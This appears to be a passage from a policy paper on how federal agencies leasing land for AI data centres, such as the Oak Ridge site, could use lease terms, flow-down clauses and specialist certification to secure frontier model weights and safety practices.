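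Private projects have the same layers. In Texas, Giga Energy is building a 60-megawatt data centre that it will own and operate for a single customer under a $1 billion lease. BIC Magazine's *Giga Energy approves $1B lease on a 60MW Texas AI data center* describes the customer only as an undisclosed American AI cloud provider, which presumably has customers of its own. If the site were on public land, the government leasing out the land might not know who was training models there either.

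### What the Oak Ridge request asks for

The Department of Energy's *Request for Proposal No. DE-ORR-0037830* (2025) offers about 245 acres at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and shows the kind of powers such a landlord keeps. The tenant can't transfer, assign or sublet without written approval, which the department may withhold for "any justifiable reason". Officials may enter at reasonable times, and at any time in an emergency. That would let an inspector enter the server hall, but not access what is on the servers or enter a developer's head office in another state.

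The department can also end the lease under conditions that the lease will define. The tenant would then have to clear the site at its own expense, unless the department chose to keep the buildings without paying for them.

The department ranks bids on five factors. Financial return to the government and the bidder's financial capability matter most, followed by the bidder's organisation and experience. The project description and the project plan matter least. None of the five concerns the safety of AI models, and security appears mainly as one of 17 items in the project plan.

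No term in the request mentions model weights, model testing, safety frameworks or reports of AI incidents. The closest term is the Security Plan, which must address "cyber, physical, supply chain, and other security risks" of the project. The department defines the project as the data centre and its energy supply, from design to demolition, so a bidder could submit a plan that covers the building and its network but not the models inside. After selection, officials will refine the plan with the winner, using existing standards, and they can demand changes throughout the lease. They could then add rules on weights stored at Oak Ridge, but those rules would bind the tenant that signed the lease and wouldn't cover dangerous capabilities or copies of the weights elsewhere.

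The terms on foreign influence are much more detailed. Each participant discloses its foreign connections and updates the disclosure within 15 business days of learning of a change. An appendix of clauses the department may include lists nine kinds of event that need advance notice, such as new directors or loans from a country of concern. One is any company from such a country gaining "physical or remote access" to project equipment. Read literally, this would cover a Chinese company renting chips over the internet, but the item appears in a list of equipment changes, so the drafters may have meant suppliers.

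Bidders should also say who will use the data centre and for how long, so the department may learn a developer's name early. It asks for commercial reasons, to judge whether the project's income will last. The lease will define the final reporting duties, which could go further than the request.

Other sites show the same pattern. NNSA described the purposes of the Savannah River lease, from designing the data centre to decommissioning it, in almost the same words as the Oak Ridge request. According to Hogan Lovells (2025), the Energy Department invited teams of data-centre operators, energy companies and infrastructure partners to apply for the Idaho National Laboratory site, and left the parties' rights and duties to the lease negotiations.

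The Army goes further on security in one respect, because it prefers data centres that can handle classified work to large commercial AI sites. The rules for classified work are strict, but they would protect the government's files, not a commercial model in the next hall. Army bases also have guarded gates, while the Oak Ridge land has no access restrictions of its own, so an inspector there would depend on the tenant's guards and gate records.

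### Flow-down clauses

A flow-down clause requires the recipient to impose the same duty on its tenants and subcontractors. The agency writes the duty into the ground lease, the owner copies it into its contract with the cloud company, and the cloud company copies it into its contract with the developer. Each company can enforce the duty against the next. The agency normally can't enforce it against the developer, because they have no contract with each other, so it has to press the owner to make the cloud company act.

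A company that copies the duty into a new contract may drop or weaken it. If the chance of that is 10% each time, the duty has an 81% chance of reaching the developer intact after two copies, and a 73% chance if a reseller adds a third.

The Oak Ridge request has a flow-down clause in its anti-kickback rules. The tenant must put the substance of the clause into all subcontracts, which the request defines as contracts for obtaining supplies, materials, equipment or services. That definition suits kickbacks, which suppliers pay to win business. But a developer that rents chips from the tenant is a customer, not a subcontractor, so a model security clause with the same wording would not cover it.

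The rule on subleases has a similar gap. A cloud customer may buy computing power without gaining a right to any part of the building, and can then argue that it has no sublease for the department to approve. To close this gap, the lease would have to require approval of any contract above some size for the use of computing power at the site.

The size threshold matters because a cloud company can have thousands of customers, most of which will never train a frontier model. A hospital that rents 20 chips to read scans does not need a clause on frontier model weights. On a campus with 500,000 chips, a threshold of 10,000 chips per customer would leave at most 50 contracts to approve at any time. As in the remote-access rule for chips, the lease should add up all the chips that one group of companies uses, directly or through others. The cloud company may not know what a customer is doing with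 the chips, but it can use its bills to show how many the customer is paying for.

The lease is harder to enforce for weights copied to another site, because neither the campus owner nor the agency, as landlord, has a right to enter the buildings where the developer keeps them. A duty can apply to the model wherever it is kept, as Executive Order 14141 tried to arrange, but only the developer can carry it out. The lease also has to say which models it covers, because a developer may train one model at several sites. A simple rule would cover any model that used the campus for at least a tenth of its training. Without such a rule, the developer could run the last stage of training elsewhere and argue that the final weights never came from the campus.

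The developer can also change which company signs the contract. Large companies often rent through a subsidiary with no staff and few assets. Because such a subsidiary has no model weights, it could keep every promise about its own weights, and the agency could collect little from it in fines. Or the developer could let the contract lapse and return under a new subsidiary that had made no promises. The Oak Ridge request requires approval for changes in who owns the project, but a customer two contracts down doesn't own any of it.

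All this is easier if the developer signs an agreement directly with the agency. The agency can insist on this by withholding its approval of large computing contracts until the developer signs. The developer's parent company should sign too and accept the duties for the whole group. Under the Oak Ridge request, a bidder can already use a parent company's guarantee as evidence that it can pay for the project, and the same kind of guarantee would work for security. The flow-down clauses would still be useful for duties that the owner and the cloud company carry out themselves.

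A cloud company with many data centres can avoid the agreement by keeping frontier developers on private land and filling the federal campus with ordinary customers. The agency would then have a compliant campus but no influence over frontier training. It can't prevent this through contract wording, but it could decide in advance whether it wants to host frontier training and, if so, choose a bidder that names the developer and brings it into the negotiations before anyone signs the lease.

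### What a leasing office can judge

Agencies probably have the legal authority to ask for such terms. The military leasing statute, 10 U.S.C. 2667, lets a secretary set terms that he or she considers will promote the national defence or be in the public interest. *Legal and Regulatory Considerations for Data Center Development on Federal Land* (Doran, Morton and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Energy Department relies on the Atomic Energy Act and the law that created the department. In the Oak Ridge request, the department reserves the right to impose whatever it needs to keep the lease in line with the law and its own policies, so a departmental policy on model security would give its officials a stronger legal basis. Duties that follow a model to other states are the most open to challenge, because a losing bidder might argue that they have nothing to do with the land.

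When a government buys computing, many of these terms are already standard. Doran and colleagues list outside certification of cybersecurity, incident reporting and audit rights among the typical terms of procurement contracts. But the Oak Ridge lease isn't a purchase, and the department states that the procurement rules don't govern it, so leasing officials have to draft each duty themselves.

Agencies that lease federal land also have to judge whether a developer meets the required standard, and they aren't well placed to do so. The official who administers the Oak Ridge lease is a real estate contracting officer, who can tell whether a bond is large enough but probably not whether a developer tested its model properly. The Energy Department has computing specialists nearby, because Oak Ridge National Laboratory runs one of the world's most powerful supercomputers. An Army base has security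 officers, but it is unlikely to employ anyone who has trained a large model.

The department already assigns other specialist questions to people outside the leasing office. Its foreign-influence reviewers work separately from the officials who judge a bid's merits. They monitor the project for the life of the lease, and the department can require a particular company to leave the project based on their findings. For environmental reviews, the department may choose a contractor and direct its work while the bidder pays. Its loan office also uses outside advisers at the applicant's expense.

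A specialist agency could certify model security in the same way. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation could confirm that a developer gave it proper access for testing. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which inspects companies that hold classified files, would be better suited to check how a developer protects its weights. Neither agency has power over a company just because it rents chips on federal land, but the developer can agree in its contract with the landlord to admit them. The Economy Act of 1932 generally lets federal agencies pay one another for services.

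The certificate should name the legal company, the models it covers, the duties the specialists checked and the date it expires. The leasing officer then only has to check whether the developer has a valid certificate. The lease should also specify what happens when a certificate lapses, because an office that ranks financial return above everything else will be tempted to overlook the lapse. The specialists need a deadline too, perhaps 60 days, because a small agency with a long queue could leave billions of dollars of chips idle. Companies can't appeal the department's decisions on foreign influence, but a developer should be able to get a second opinion on a technical finding, since honest experts may disagree about it.

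### An invented campus

In a hypothetical case, the owner of a one-gigawatt campus leases the land from the federal government and puts up the buildings. A cloud operator rents them and installs 500,000 chips, each drawing two kilowatts including cooling. A frontier developer rents 200,000 of the chips, and some 3,000 smaller customers share the rest. The developer trains its models on the campus and serves them both there and from six private data centres. The developer and its parent company have signed an agreement with the leasing agency.

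The table is an illustration, and its intervals and remedies are starting points for a negotiation.

| Practice | Firm bound | Evidence | Checker | How often | Remedy short of eviction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guard the buildings | Owner | Gate records, a walk round the site | The agency's own security staff | Monthly, unannounced | 30 days to fix the gap, after which the agency hires guards and bills the owner |
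| Pass the terms on | Owner and cloud operator | Signed contracts | The agency's lawyers | Before each large contract starts | The customer can't start |
| Account for chips and large customers | Cloud operator | Serial numbers, bills, electricity meters | Agency inspectors | Every six months | No new chips on site until the figures agree |
| Have two people approve each copy of the weights, at every site | Developer and parent | Copy records, access logs | An assessor the agency picks by lot | Yearly, and after each new frontier model | The developer loses a tenth of its chips until it fixes the problem |
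| Report incidents within 72 hours | Developer and cloud operator | Reports, internal incident logs | Specialist agency | Each incident, plus a quarterly statement | A charge for concealment, none for reporting |
| Follow the safety framework attached to the agreement | Developer and parent | Test reports, dated decisions | Outside auditor | Yearly, and before a larger training run | The larger run can't start on the campus |
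| Give government testers access before release | Developer | The testers' dated checklist | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Each major model | Training of the next model on the campus waits |

Each firm should be held responsible only for what it controls, so the data centre's owner shouldn't lose its lease because a researcher at the developer copied a file, and the developer shouldn't be penalised for a broken fence.

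Suppose the assessor finds three unapproved copies of the weights at a private data centre. The agency gives the developer 30 days to explain how it happened and either delete the copies or approve them properly. If the developer does nothing, the cloud operator switches off 20,000 of the chips the developer rents. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that is about $29 million of computing a month. The developer's contract should oblige it to keep paying for the idle chips, or the cost would fall on the cloud operator. After another 90 days the cut could rise to half the developer's chips, worth $144 million a month. The last step would be to remove the developer from the campus and leave the owner and the cloud operator in place.

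Officials are more likely to take steps of this size than to evict anyone. But the cloud operator has to cut its biggest customer's chip supply, and may prefer to pretend it has done so. Switching off 20,000 chips would reduce the campus's power use by about 40 megawatts, or 4%, which ordinary changes in other customers' demand could easily hide. The agency would therefore need a separate meter for each hall and a right to penalise the operator if the reading doesn't fall. The cut will hurt the developer less if it has spare chips elsewhere.

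Courts generally enforce a charge for a breach if it was agreed in advance as compensation, but not if it is simply a punishment, and it is hard to put a figure on the harm from a late incident report. The agency could tie the charge to its own costs, such as extra inspections. It could also set the rent high and give a rebate for compliance. The rebate must not take the rent below fair market value, which is the least the Army can accept. A project on federal land at Oak Ridge may also have trouble getting an Energy Department loan guarantee if it pays less than that. To make sure it can collect, the agency can ask for a bond, as Oak Ridge already does for the cost of clearing the site.

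Phased leases offer another remedy, because an agency that releases land in stages can withhold the next stage until a problem is fixed. NNSA is negotiating such a lease with Amentum. Withholding land puts pressure on the owner, which could then press the cloud operator, but this works only while the agency still has land to release.

The owner's lenders will want to read these terms before they lend. They can probably accept a developer losing chips for a month, but not the risk that its mistake could end the lease that secures their loan. The contracts should therefore give lenders notice of any breach and time to fix it, and say who makes decisions during a dispute. In a RAND exercise, 14 federal and industry participants worked through a crisis at an imagined federal data-centre site, where local opposition, lawsuits and infrastructure disputes grew into overlapping legal, political and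 security crises.
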